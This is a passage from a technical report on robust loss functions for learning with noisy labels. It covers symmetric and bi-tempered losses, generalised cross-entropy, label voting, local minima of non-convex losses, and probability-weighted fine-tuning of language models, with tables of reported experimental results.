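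For other losses, the sum depends on the prediction. The table compares an even prediction with a confident one for three classes.

| Loss | Sum at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Sum at (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 2 | 2 |
| Multiclass sigmoid | 3 | 3 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.5 | 2.54 | 3.62 |
| Squared error | 2 | 3.88 |
| Bi-tempered, t1 = 0.5 | 1.69 | 3.56 |
| Log loss | 3.30 | 9.23 |

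The multiclass sigmoid loss is symmetric because each pair of classes contributes φ(t) + φ(−t) = 1 to the sum of the loss over all k labels. For losses that are not symmetric, symmetric noise adds a penalty on confident predictions, whether they are right or wrong. The penalty equals ν/(k − 1) times the average of that sum. With the log loss it has no upper limit, which kept w1 small in the four-example problem.

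If the sum always lies between A and B, comparing the two risks shows that the minimiser of the noisy risk has a clean surrogate risk at most

ν(B − A) / (k − 1 − kν)

above the lowest in the model class. For three classes and 30% noise, this is 0.55 for the squared error and 0.63 for the bi-tempered loss at t1 = 0.5. Both losses have a maximum of 2, so the guarantee is weak, but the log loss has none at all.

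A symmetric loss can't be strictly proper, even after a change of link. Its values over the k classes sum to a constant C, so when all classes are equally probable, the conditional risk is C/k whatever the activations are. Minimizing that risk therefore doesn't recover the posterior. The bi-tempered loss is strictly proper, so it isn't symmetric and can't have the mean absolute error's exact protection against wrong labels.

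A symmetric loss also cannot be convex over all activations unless it is affine. If every L_i is convex, then L_1 is also concave, because it equals a constant minus the sum of the other losses. For two classes, the affine case is the "unhinged" loss 1 − t, where t is the margin. Ghosh and colleagues credit earlier work with proving its robustness. This loss has no minimum unless the weights are bounded. On the four examples, limiting the length of w makes the best w proportional to (1.06, 0.06), which classifies all four correctly. So convexity alone does not cause the failure, but among convex losses only affine ones have this exact protection against wrong labels.

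Several later losses start from the same symmetry condition. Dividing any positive loss by its sum over the classes makes it symmetric, a method that *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) credits to Ma and colleagues. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* proposes another general method. Applying it to generalised cross-entropy gives a family of losses that runs from a multiclass unhinged loss to the mean absolute error. Partly because symmetric losses tend to underfit, *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) defines a wider family that includes them.

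### When noise changes the most probable class

Annotators mistake wolves for dogs more often than for lorries, so label errors are not uniform. Suppose that 30% of class 1 examples are labelled class 2 and all other labels are right. An input with posterior (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) then has the noisy posterior (0.35, 0.45, 0.2). Minimising any consistent loss, convex or not, leads to predicting class 2 there, which raises the error rate on true labels from 0.5 to 0.7.

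If an input certainly belongs to class 1, the same noise gives (0.7, 0.3, 0), and class 1 remains the most likely label. This is why Ghosh and colleagues could extend their result to class-dependent noise only for problems where some model reaches zero loss on clean labels. They also require that each class keeps its own label more often than it receives any particular wrong one, and that the loss for any one label never exceeds C/(k − 1). The mean absolute error meets this last condition.

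The noise rate can also depend on the input, with errors spread evenly over the wrong classes. If the rate at each input is below (k − 1)/k, the noise preserves the order of the class probabilities, so it doesn't change the optimal predictions of an unrestricted model. It can affect a restricted model, because the noisy risk gives less weight to noisier inputs. Ghosh and colleagues show that minimizing the noisy risk of a symmetric loss gives a clean risk of at most ρ/(1 − kν_max/(k − 1)), where ρ is the lowest clean risk in the model class and ν_max is the highest noise rate. With ten classes and a maximum rate of 50%, the clean risk is at most 2.25 times ρ.

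A strictly proper loss has an advantage here if the pattern of label errors is known. Minimizing the loss gives the whole noisy posterior, (0.35, 0.45, 0.2), from which one can calculate the clean posterior, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Minimizing the mean absolute error gives only class 2, and no later correction can recover class 1 from that.

Sypherd, Nock and Sankar, in *Being Properly Improper*, instead build the correction into the loss, using the twist-proper α-loss (the earlier two-temperature loss with α = 1/t1). If one of two classes has clean probability η and noisy probability η̃, the right setting is

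α = ln(η/(1 − η)) / ln(η̃/(1 − η̃)).

At 20% symmetric noise, the α that recovers the clean posterior η rises from about 1.7 when η is near one half to 2.44 at η = 0.95, and it grows without limit as η approaches 1, so a single α can correct all inputs only approximately. Sypherd, Nock and Sankar prove that if noise pulls every posterior towards one half without crossing it, some fixed α above 1 gives a smaller average KL divergence from the clean posterior than the log loss does, but their proof does not identify that α. If the noise rate is known, minimizing the log loss and then applying the formula for η gives the exact clean posterior in the limit, so the α-loss is most useful when the rate is known only roughly.

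A positive α never changes which class is most probable, so it can't correct for noise that does. The paper extends the loss to negative α, which swaps the two classes, but using it requires knowing the inputs where the noise swapped them. In the paper's boosting experiments, the α-loss was generally more robust to flipped labels than AdaBoost and XGBoost, two standard boosting methods. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the loss, because the algorithms also differed.

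### Collecting several labels for each example

A convex loss can also become robust if the labels improve. In *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, Cheng and Duchi (2026) study training on the majority vote of several people who label each example independently.

On Long and Servedio's four examples with 10% label noise, a majority vote of three labels is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the linear classifier that minimises the log loss still misclassifies the penalizers. With five labels, the vote is wrong 0.86% of the time, and minimising the same convex loss gives a linear classifier that is correct on all four examples.

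Cheng and Duchi prove a general version of this. They show that, without aggregation, the surrogate minimiser among linear models can point in a direction almost perpendicular to the best one, even when a linear model matches the Bayes classifier. With majority votes, the error rate approaches the Bayes risk as the number of labels per example grows. This requires the loss to be consistent and to tend to zero when the true class leads every other by a growing amount. The model class must contain a Bayes classifier and all positive multiples of its members, and each input must have a single most probable class. A majority vote over many labels almost always gives the most probable class, so the problem becomes nearly free of noise, and scaling up the right classifier drives the loss towards zero.

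Voting can even make an inconsistent loss select the most probable class. At the posterior (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the Crammer–Singer hinge is minimized at a tie because no class has probability above 1/2. With eleven labels per example and random tie-breaking, class 1 wins the vote with probability 0.504, and the minimum moves to activations that select class 1. More labels are needed when the most probable class has a smaller lead. If that lead is at least a fixed amount at every input, Cheng and Duchi show that a number of labels proportional to ln k is enough for a linear excess-risk bound.

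Most of their guarantees hold only as the number of labels per example goes to infinity, and many datasets have just one. Voting also can't correct a mistake that is more common than the right answer. If the label posterior is (0.35, 0.45, 0.2) because people confuse class 1 with class 2, more votes make the wrong label more likely to win.

### Experiments with added noise

Ghosh and colleagues changed training labels at random in two image datasets and four text datasets, trained small networks on them, and measured accuracy on clean test sets. The table gives average accuracy over six runs for four of the datasets, without noise and with 60% symmetric noise.

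| Test accuracy (%), 0% → 60% noise | Log loss | Squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.4 → 58.9 | 99.2 → 97.7 | 99.2 → 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 78.1 → 30.8 | 80.7 → 52.6 | 78.1 → 53.3 |
| Reuters newswire | 78.4 → 46.7 | 79.2 → 40.8 | 80.8 → 63.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 80.1 → 64.4 | 80.0 → 63.5 | 78.9 → 73.2 |

The mean absolute error did best under noise on all four datasets. Ghosh and colleagues' description of the squared error as falling between the mean absolute error and the log loss holds only for the image datasets. On the two text datasets, the squared error did slightly worse than the log loss, even though it is bounded and the log loss is not, so boundedness alone is a poor predictor of robustness.

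The theorem on symmetric losses explains only part of these results. It concerns the average over all possible noisy labels, whereas a training set contains one draw. A network that memorises that draw, wrong labels included, has zero mean absolute error on the training set. If such a network still does well on clean test data, the explanation must involve how training proceeds as well as where the minimum lies.

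Amid and colleagues tested the bi-tempered loss in 2019 by corrupting a fraction of the training labels. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, they trained a 56-layer network for 50,000 steps. They searched over learning rates and over the temperatures t1, from 0.5 to 1, and t2, from 1 to 4, and chose t1 = 0.8 and t2 = 1.2. They reported accuracy on a test set with clean labels, using the checkpoint that did best on a validation set with equally noisy labels.

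| Corrupted labels | Log loss | Bi-tempered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.03 | 75.30 | 1.27 |
| 10% | 69.94 | 73.30 | 3.36 |
| 20% | 66.39 | 70.69 | 4.30 |
| 30% | 63.00 | 67.45 | 4.45 |
| 40% | 53.17 | 62.55 | 9.38 |
| 50% | 52.96 | 57.80 | 4.84 |

The paper's summary gives the result at 40% noise, where the bi-tempered loss leads the log loss by about twice as much as at 30% or 50%. The log loss result falls by almost ten points between 30% and 40% noise but by only 0.2 points between 40% and 50%, which suggests that it was unusually poor at 40%. The table better supports a gain of four to five points at noise rates from 20% to 50%. Some of this gain may come from tuning the bi-tempered loss's two extra parameters, since it also does better than the log loss when no labels are corrupted.

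On MNIST with 40% noise, the bi-tempered loss had a smaller gain, reaching 98.56% accuracy against 97.64% for the log loss, and on clean labels the log loss was slightly better. In the training curves, accuracy on clean test data rose and then fell with both losses as the networks fitted the wrong labels, but the fall began later and was smaller with the bi-tempered loss.

A likely reason is the gradient factor p_y^(t2 − t1), which Amid and Warmuth describe as damping examples whose observed label has a low probability. With the CIFAR-100 temperatures, the factor is 0.06 when the model gives the observed label probability 0.001. Such a label may well be wrong, and it has little influence on the weights. A correct label on a hard example also loses influence.

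### Noise closer to real mistakes

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, already contains some wrong labels. Amid and colleagues trained on it with t1 = 0.9 and t2 = 1.05, which makes the loss much closer to the log loss. The same factor is about 0.35 at a probability of 0.001. Accuracy rose from 76.33% to 76.75% for a 50-layer network and from 71.33% to 71.62% for an 18-layer network. The reported spreads were between 0.07 and 0.16 points, so the gains are probably real, but they are far smaller than the gains with heavy artificial noise.

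More recent comparisons have not shown a general advantage for non-convex losses. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* calls the results of its new symmetric losses promising on symmetric, asymmetric and natural noise. Mohri and Zhong tested a convex loss, a one-sided version of their linear-core surrogate that has a constant slope at all margins below 1. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, with artificial noise that flipped labels more often on ambiguous images. They chose the best q for generalised cross-entropy separately at each noise rate.

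| Noise rate | Log loss | Generalised cross-entropy, best q | One-sided linear-core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.20 | 83.23 | 84.24 |
| 40% | 72.88 | 72.93 | 75.49 |
| 60% | 37.50 | 37.57 | 39.86 |

Generalised cross-entropy is non-convex and was designed for noisy labels, yet it never beat the log loss by more than 0.1 points. This may be because the search settled on small values of q, since generalised cross-entropy approaches the log loss as q goes to zero. The convex linear-core loss was one to three points better. Mohri and Zhong attribute this to its constant slope, which limits a mislabelled example's influence on each training step, however badly the model fits the wrong label, even though the loss is unbounded. The result is a counterexample to the idea that robustness requires a non-convex loss. It does not establish a ranking of convex and non-convex losses, because the paper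 does not report the spread over repeated runs and the noise was still artificial.

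## Whether training reaches the minimum of a non-convex loss

If a surrogate loss is consistent, the error rate approaches the Bayes risk as the surrogate risk approaches its infimum. Gradient descent follows the slope of the risk downhill, so it can end in a local minimum that is not global, or nearly stop where the slope is close to zero. A convex loss on a linear model has no such local minima. With a non-convex loss, both problems are possible, and they have different causes.

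### One input has no false minima

If the activations at a single input can vary freely and every class has positive probability at that input, the bi-tempered conditional risk has exactly one stationary point (a point where the gradient is zero). This derivation is original to this report.

As before, the derivative of the conditional risk with respect to p_i is p_i^(−t1)(p_i − η_i). When t2 is at least 1, the link is smooth and has a smooth inverse, up to a constant added to all activations. The gradient in the activations is therefore zero exactly when no small shift of probability from one class to another changes the risk to first order. That requires the derivatives to share a common value c:

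p_i − η_i = c p_i^t1 for every class i.

Summing over the classes gives zero on the left, because p and η both sum to one, and c times a positive number on the right. So c = 0 and p = η.

If some η_i is zero, the risk has no finite stationary point, because p_i is positive at all finite activations. Generalised cross-entropy with q below 1 behaves similarly, and its one stationary point is at the sharpened posterior. Mean absolute error has no finite stationary point unless all classes are equally probable, in which case its risk is constant.

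A false minimum can therefore arise only because different inputs share weights. If small changes to the weights could move the activations at all training inputs independently in every direction, then by the chain rule the gradient with respect to the weights would be zero only where the gradient with respect to the activations is zero at every input. Large networks on small datasets may satisfy this condition. It cannot hold on ImageNet, where a 50-layer network has about 25 million weights but 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes give more than a billion activations.

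### Many minima in a single neuron

A loss can have a local minimum that is not global even with only two inputs and one weight. In this example, the inputs x = 10 and x = 0.7 are equally common, and class 1 has probability 0.55 at the first and 0.25 at the second. The model's score for class 1 minus its score for the other class is wx. Training minimises the squared error after softmax, which is the bi-tempered loss at t1 = 0 and t2 = 1 up to a factor of two.

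The surrogate excess has a minimum of 0.064 at w ≈ 0.013 and another of 0.303 at w ≈ −1.57. Between them it rises to 0.322, near w = −0.55, so gradient descent from w = −1 ends in the higher minimum. The log loss has a single minimum, also near w = 0.013. The higher surrogate minimum has the lower error rate, because this model is too limited for a lower surrogate risk to mean fewer errors. At the higher minimum the model predicts class 2 at both inputs, with an error rate of 0.40, and at the lower minimum it predicts class 1 at both, with an error rate of 0.60.

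The two data points come from *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, 1996). The paper proves that the loss of a single neuron trained on n examples with d features can have ⌊n/d⌋^d distinct local minima, where ⌊·⌋ rounds down. Ten examples with two features can produce 25, and 100 examples with ten features can produce ten billion.

The construction starts with one feature. A bounded loss becomes flat when the weight is large, so each example affects the shape of the risk only over a limited range of weights. Adding an example with a much larger x creates a new minimum very close to w = 0. The old minima remain because the new example's loss is almost constant farther from 0. Repeating this gives n minima for n examples. In the version with d features, each example has only one non-zero feature. The risk is then a sum of d separate functions, one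 per weight, and every combination of their minima is a minimum of the sum.

The theorem requires only that the loss be a continuous, bounded function of the activation and that it be zero only when the prediction equals the target. The two-class bi-tempered loss meets these conditions if we take the posteriors as targets. However, this is a worst-case result. The proof uses inputs of very different sizes, and Auer and colleagues left open whether natural data ever produce so many minima.

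### When the model can represent the posterior

The same paper also proves that if some weight vector w0 fits every target exactly, and the loss grows as the prediction moves away from the target, then a single neuron has no minima worse than w0.

For a proper loss, a model fits every target if it can represent the posterior η at every input. The argument then covers any two-class linear model trained with the bi-tempered loss. Let w0 be the weight vector that represents the posterior, and let w be any other. Along the straight line from w0 to w, the lead of class 1 at each input moves steadily away from its best value, so the predicted probability moves steadily away from η. With two classes, the expected value of a proper loss never falls along such a path. The risk therefore never falls either, and w cannot be a strictly worse local minimum. With three or more classes, the predicted probabilities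 follow a curve through the simplex, and the argument no longer applies.

With a small change, the argument also works for generalised cross-entropy, although this loss is not proper. If softmax applied to the lead w0·x gives the true posterior, the loss at each input x is smallest when the lead is w0·x/(1 − q). The weight vector w0/(1 − q) gives this lead at every input, and there is no worse local minimum. At q = 0.7 these weights are 3.3 times as long as w0. Sypherd and colleagues have also analysed the landscape of this family, the α-loss, in the logistic model.

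These arguments apply to the average loss over the whole distribution. The loss on a finite sample deviates randomly from this average, which could create additional local minima. *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (2016) addresses this problem for two-class linear classification with the squared loss. It assumes that the labels come from a model of the same form and restricts the weights to a ball. Under these assumptions and some technical conditions, the training risk has a unique local minimiser in the ball, and gradient descent gets within ε of that minimiser in a number of steps proportional to ln(1/ε).

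So the false minima of bounded losses in linear models come from a mismatch between the model and the posterior. Real data rarely match a linear model exactly, and no comparable theorem covers deep networks trained with these losses.

### Flat regions and underfitting

Flat regions are a problem even when there is only one minimum. Auer and colleagues described in 1996 how the squared error, applied after a logistic function, becomes flat wherever the prediction is confidently wrong, whereas the log loss becomes flat only at its minimum.

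More classes make this worse, because an untrained network gives each class a probability of about 1/k. For generalised cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the correct class's activation has size p_y^q (1 − p_y). For the bi-tempered loss, the gradient formula of Amid and colleagues gives a size of k^(t1−t2)(1 − 1/k) when all predicted probabilities are equal.

| Slope in the correct activation, uniform predictions | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
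|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| Bi-tempered, t1 = 0.9, t2 = 1.05 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.008 |
| Squared error | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.09 | 0.001 |

At the start of training, the mean absolute error has a tenth of the log loss's slope with ten classes and a thousandth with 1,000 classes. This fits the experiments of Ghosh and colleagues, where the mean absolute error trained as well as the log loss on clean CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

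Training can succeed despite a small slope. If every example's slope is 100 times too small, a larger learning rate compensates, and many optimisers rescale their steps automatically. Amid and colleagues used such an optimiser to train on MNIST with t1 = 0.5 and t2 = 4, for which the slope at uniform predictions is about 0.0003, and reached 99.24% accuracy on clean labels.

Lin and Ie (2026) point out in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* that rescaling a loss in this family cannot change how the slopes of different examples compare. At q = 0.7, an example whose true class has probability 0.001 has a slope about 39 times smaller than one at probability 0.5, whereas under the log loss its slope is twice as large as the other's. At q = 0.7, classes that the network learns late therefore have little influence on the shared weights and may never catch up.

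Lin and Ie also calculate how long a single example takes to recover from a low starting probability p_0. They study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with tiny steps, and assume that the gradient of ln p_y has bounded size. If that size is constant, the time needed to reach probability 0.5 is proportional to

- ln(0.5/p_0) for the log loss
- (p_0^(−q) − 0.5^(−q))/q for generalised cross-entropy.

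With p_0 = 0.001, these times are 6 units for the log loss, 178 for q = 0.7, and 998 for the mean absolute error. The same factor governs how fast the model fits a wrong label, so a loss that slows the memorisation of wrong labels also slows the learning of any label to which the model initially gives a low probability.

Bondugula and colleagues report underfitting of this kind. They trained 50-layer networks on two collections of web images with real label errors: 50 classes of WebVision, and Clothing-1M, which has a million training images. On both, generalised cross-entropy with q ≈ 0.71 performed much worse than a convex loss they had designed to avoid underfitting.

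### A convex version of generalised cross-entropy

Their alternative keeps the loss on probabilities, (1 − p_y^q)/q, and replaces softmax with a link fitted to it:

p_i = [1 + q(a_i − λ)]_+^(1/q), with λ chosen so that the entries sum to one.

Bondugula and colleagues write this with β = 1/q and find λ by bisection. The link is the tempered softmax at temperature 1 − q. Because this temperature is below 1, a class whose activation is far enough below the largest gets a probability of exactly zero. As q approaches zero, the link becomes ordinary softmax.

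As long as p_y is positive, substituting the link into the loss gives

L_y(a) = λ(a) − a_y,

and this is convex because λ is a convex function of the activations. Once p_y reaches zero, (1 − p_y^q)/q stops at 1/q, but λ(a) − a_y keeps growing. With two classes, q = 0.5 and the true class behind by 10, the convex loss is 10, whereas ordinary generalised cross-entropy never exceeds 2. The minimax version therefore gives up boundedness, as any useful convex loss over all activations must.

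The name "minimax" comes from how they derive the loss. Consider all distributions that have the same inputs as the data and roughly match the average features of the training set. The method picks the classifier whose expected loss is lowest under the worst of these distributions. Its output p and the worst-case class probabilities r are related by

r_i proportional to p_i^(1−q).

The vector r is flatter than p. The slope of the loss in activation i is r_i − 1 if i is the observed class and r_i otherwise. When all activations are equal, r is uniform, so with 1,000 classes the slope in the observed class's activation has magnitude 0.999, the same as for the log loss.

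The conditional risk is lowest when r = η. For η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and q = 0.5, the classifier's output is then (0.658, 0.237, 0.105), the same distorted vector that ordinary generalised cross-entropy gives. But r is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so anyone who needs the posterior can use r.

Bondugula and colleagues prove classification calibration for q below 1 by examining an exact minimiser. The same approach left a gap in the proof for the bi-tempered loss, which has no minimiser when a class is impossible. For q below 1 the gap is easy to close, because the link reaches zero at finite activations and a minimiser therefore exists at every posterior. A sequence that approaches the minimum can still send the activations of impossible classes to minus infinity, but raising them to any level where their predicted probability is still zero leaves the other probabilities and the loss unchanged. The remaining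 activations stay bounded, so the adjusted sequence has a limit point that is a minimiser and ranks the classes correctly.

They then compared the losses on standard image datasets, choosing q by cross-validation. The table gives results for clean labels and for 40% symmetric noise, averaged over five runs. Static calibration error measures confidence calibration using the probabilities of all classes instead of only the top one.

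| Clean → 40% noise | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 calibration error (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax version | 91.0 → 83.5 | 5.5 → 12.2 | 64.4 → 52.7 | 22.2 → 23.5 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 90.6 → 83.8 | 6.1 → 13.0 | 64.8 → 51.4 | 22.9 → 37.2 |
| Log loss | 90.8 → 77.3 | 5.7 → 25.3 | 64.7 → 42.3 | 22.2 → 6.1 |

Once q is tuned, convexity makes little difference to accuracy on these datasets. On noisy FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, the non-convex version was about one point more accurate. On noisy CIFAR-100, the minimax version had a lower calibration error than the non-convex version. The log loss had a far lower calibration error than either, but its accuracy was ten points lower. On Adult, a two-class table of census data, the calibration error with clean labels was 1.2% for the non-convex version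 and 7.9% for the minimax version.

The clearest advantage of the minimax version is that it trains faster when q is fixed at about 0.71. On CIFAR-100, it needed far fewer passes through the data to match the accuracy that generalised cross-entropy reached after 50 passes. Both losses used a learning rate of 0.01, but with 100 classes, generalised cross-entropy, the non-convex loss, starts with a slope about 27 times smaller. Tuning the learning rate separately for each loss might close part of the gap in speed.

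### What convexity in the last layer is worth

A convex loss guarantees that gradient descent can find the best weights for the last layer if the layers below are fixed, but not if they are trained too. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) extends the result of Auer and colleagues to ReLU neurons, the usual kind in modern networks. It shows that some datasets create exponentially many poor local minima for a single neuron, even when the loss is convex in the neuron's output. In the construction, each of the d coordinates has one good and one bad minimum, which gives 2^d combinations. The chance of starting in a poor region approaches one exponentially fast as d grows, although some weights bring the loss close to zero.

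In a deep network, the remaining benefit of a convex loss is the size of its gradient. The loss never becomes less steep as an example's score gets worse, so a badly misclassified example still produces a substantial gradient for the layers below. This is probably why the minimax version trains faster.

But a non-convex loss can still have a useful slope. The bi-tempered loss that Amid and colleagues used on ImageNet is non-convex and bounded, yet it starts with about a third of the log loss's slope and gave slightly higher accuracy than the log loss. The slope at the probabilities where training begins seems to matter more than convexity.

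### Fine-tuning language models on the token probability

Language models are a good test of whether training reaches the minimum of a non-convex loss, because fine-tuning can start from almost any probability. A pretrained model may already assign the correct token a high probability, or one near zero.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiply each token's log loss by the probability that the model currently gives the token, treating that factor as a constant when computing the gradient. They call the method Dynamic Fine-Tuning. Since p times the slope of −ln p is the slope of −p, its gradient is exactly that of the mean absolute error. Related methods also correspond to losses on p:

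- *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) describes a method that weights each token by exp(−loss/τ). This equals p^(1/τ), so apart from normalisation the gradient is that of generalised cross-entropy with q = 1/τ.
- *GFT* (2026) applies the weight p only to tokens below a confidence threshold. Above it, the gradient is that of the log loss.

*Beyond Log Likelihood* compares the log loss with −p on tasks that differ in how well the pretrained model already predicts the training text. The puzzles in the last row use words drawn in large letters made of text characters.

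| Task and model | Average token probability before fine-tuning | Score with log loss | Score with −p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Mathematics, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.50 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

The slopes explain the last row. At a probability of 0.01, the log loss has a slope of 0.99 and −p has a slope of 0.0099. In mathematics, the gain seems to come from ignoring unlikely tokens. The log loss restricted to tokens with probability at least 0.2 scored 38.2 on the first task, slightly better than −p. When the model is already good, a token to which it assigns very low probability may be an error, or one of many acceptable ways to phrase a step.

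Wu and colleagues found the same pattern. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score was 15.9 before fine-tuning, 18.0 after fine-tuning with the log loss, and 31.6 with their method. On factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the log loss raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while their method lowered it to 30.1%. They also tried weighting by the probability of the whole answer, but that probability is so small that the model hardly changed, scoring 15.8 on the mathematics benchmarks.

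Lin and Ie apply the loss family to whole answers, summing each answer's probability over all the reasoning that could lead to it. At q = 1, minimising the loss is the same as maximising expected reward in reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. They trained models to answer questions about financial reports without any instructions, so the models also had to discover the answer format. The table converts their parameter, which runs in the opposite direction, to q.

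| Accuracy of one sampled answer (%) | Qwen 3 0.6B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 (log loss) | 21.9 | 38.4 | 33.8 |
| q = 0.15 | not tested | 45.0 | not tested |
| q = 0.25 | 30.5 | 0 | 45.2 |
| q = 0.5 | 0 | not tested | 43.7 |
| q = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the smallest model, they estimated the initial probability of a correct answer at no more than one in 100 million. From that starting point, the formula for the recovery time gives about 18 units for the log loss, 395 at q = 0.25, 20,000 at q = 0.5 and 100 million at q = 1. As these times would suggest, training at q = 0.5 or above never began to improve the model.

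Among the values of q that worked, a small positive one gave better single answers than the log loss and was more robust. Replacing 20% of the training answers with wrong ones lowered the smallest model's score by 6.3 points with the log loss and by 0.9 points at q = 0.25. Most of these figures come from single runs.

The choice of q also changes what the trained model generates. At the minimum of the log loss, the model produces next tokens in their true proportions, whereas at the minimum of −p it always produces the most probable one. It also does this at the minimum of −p^10, another objective in *Beyond Log Likelihood*. That objective is concave in p but still meets the criterion for consistency derived earlier.

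Wu and colleagues observed a change in this direction. After training with their method, more tokens in the training text had very high or very low probabilities. Those with the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and common words such as "the" and "let". Several continuations are often acceptable where these tokens appear, so a model that strongly favors one will give the others almost no probability.

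Wu and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A model trained with the log loss would also make fewer unlikely choices if sampled at a lower temperature, so part of the reported gain may come from a sharper distribution rather than better reasoning.

Sharpening also reduces the variety of sampled answers. For Gemma 4 E4B in Lin and Ie's experiment, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers was correct fell from 71.2% with the log loss to 69.8% at q = 0.25 and 63.0% at q = 0.5. Single answers were nevertheless more accurate at both values of q than with the log loss.

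Choosing the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable text, either. Suppose 60% of answers begin with A, followed equally often by C or D, and 40% are B followed by E. A model at the minimum of the token-level −p starts with A and produces an answer of probability 0.3, although BE has probability 0.4. Minimising −p for whole answers would select BE, but training recovers most slowly from a low starting probability under that loss.
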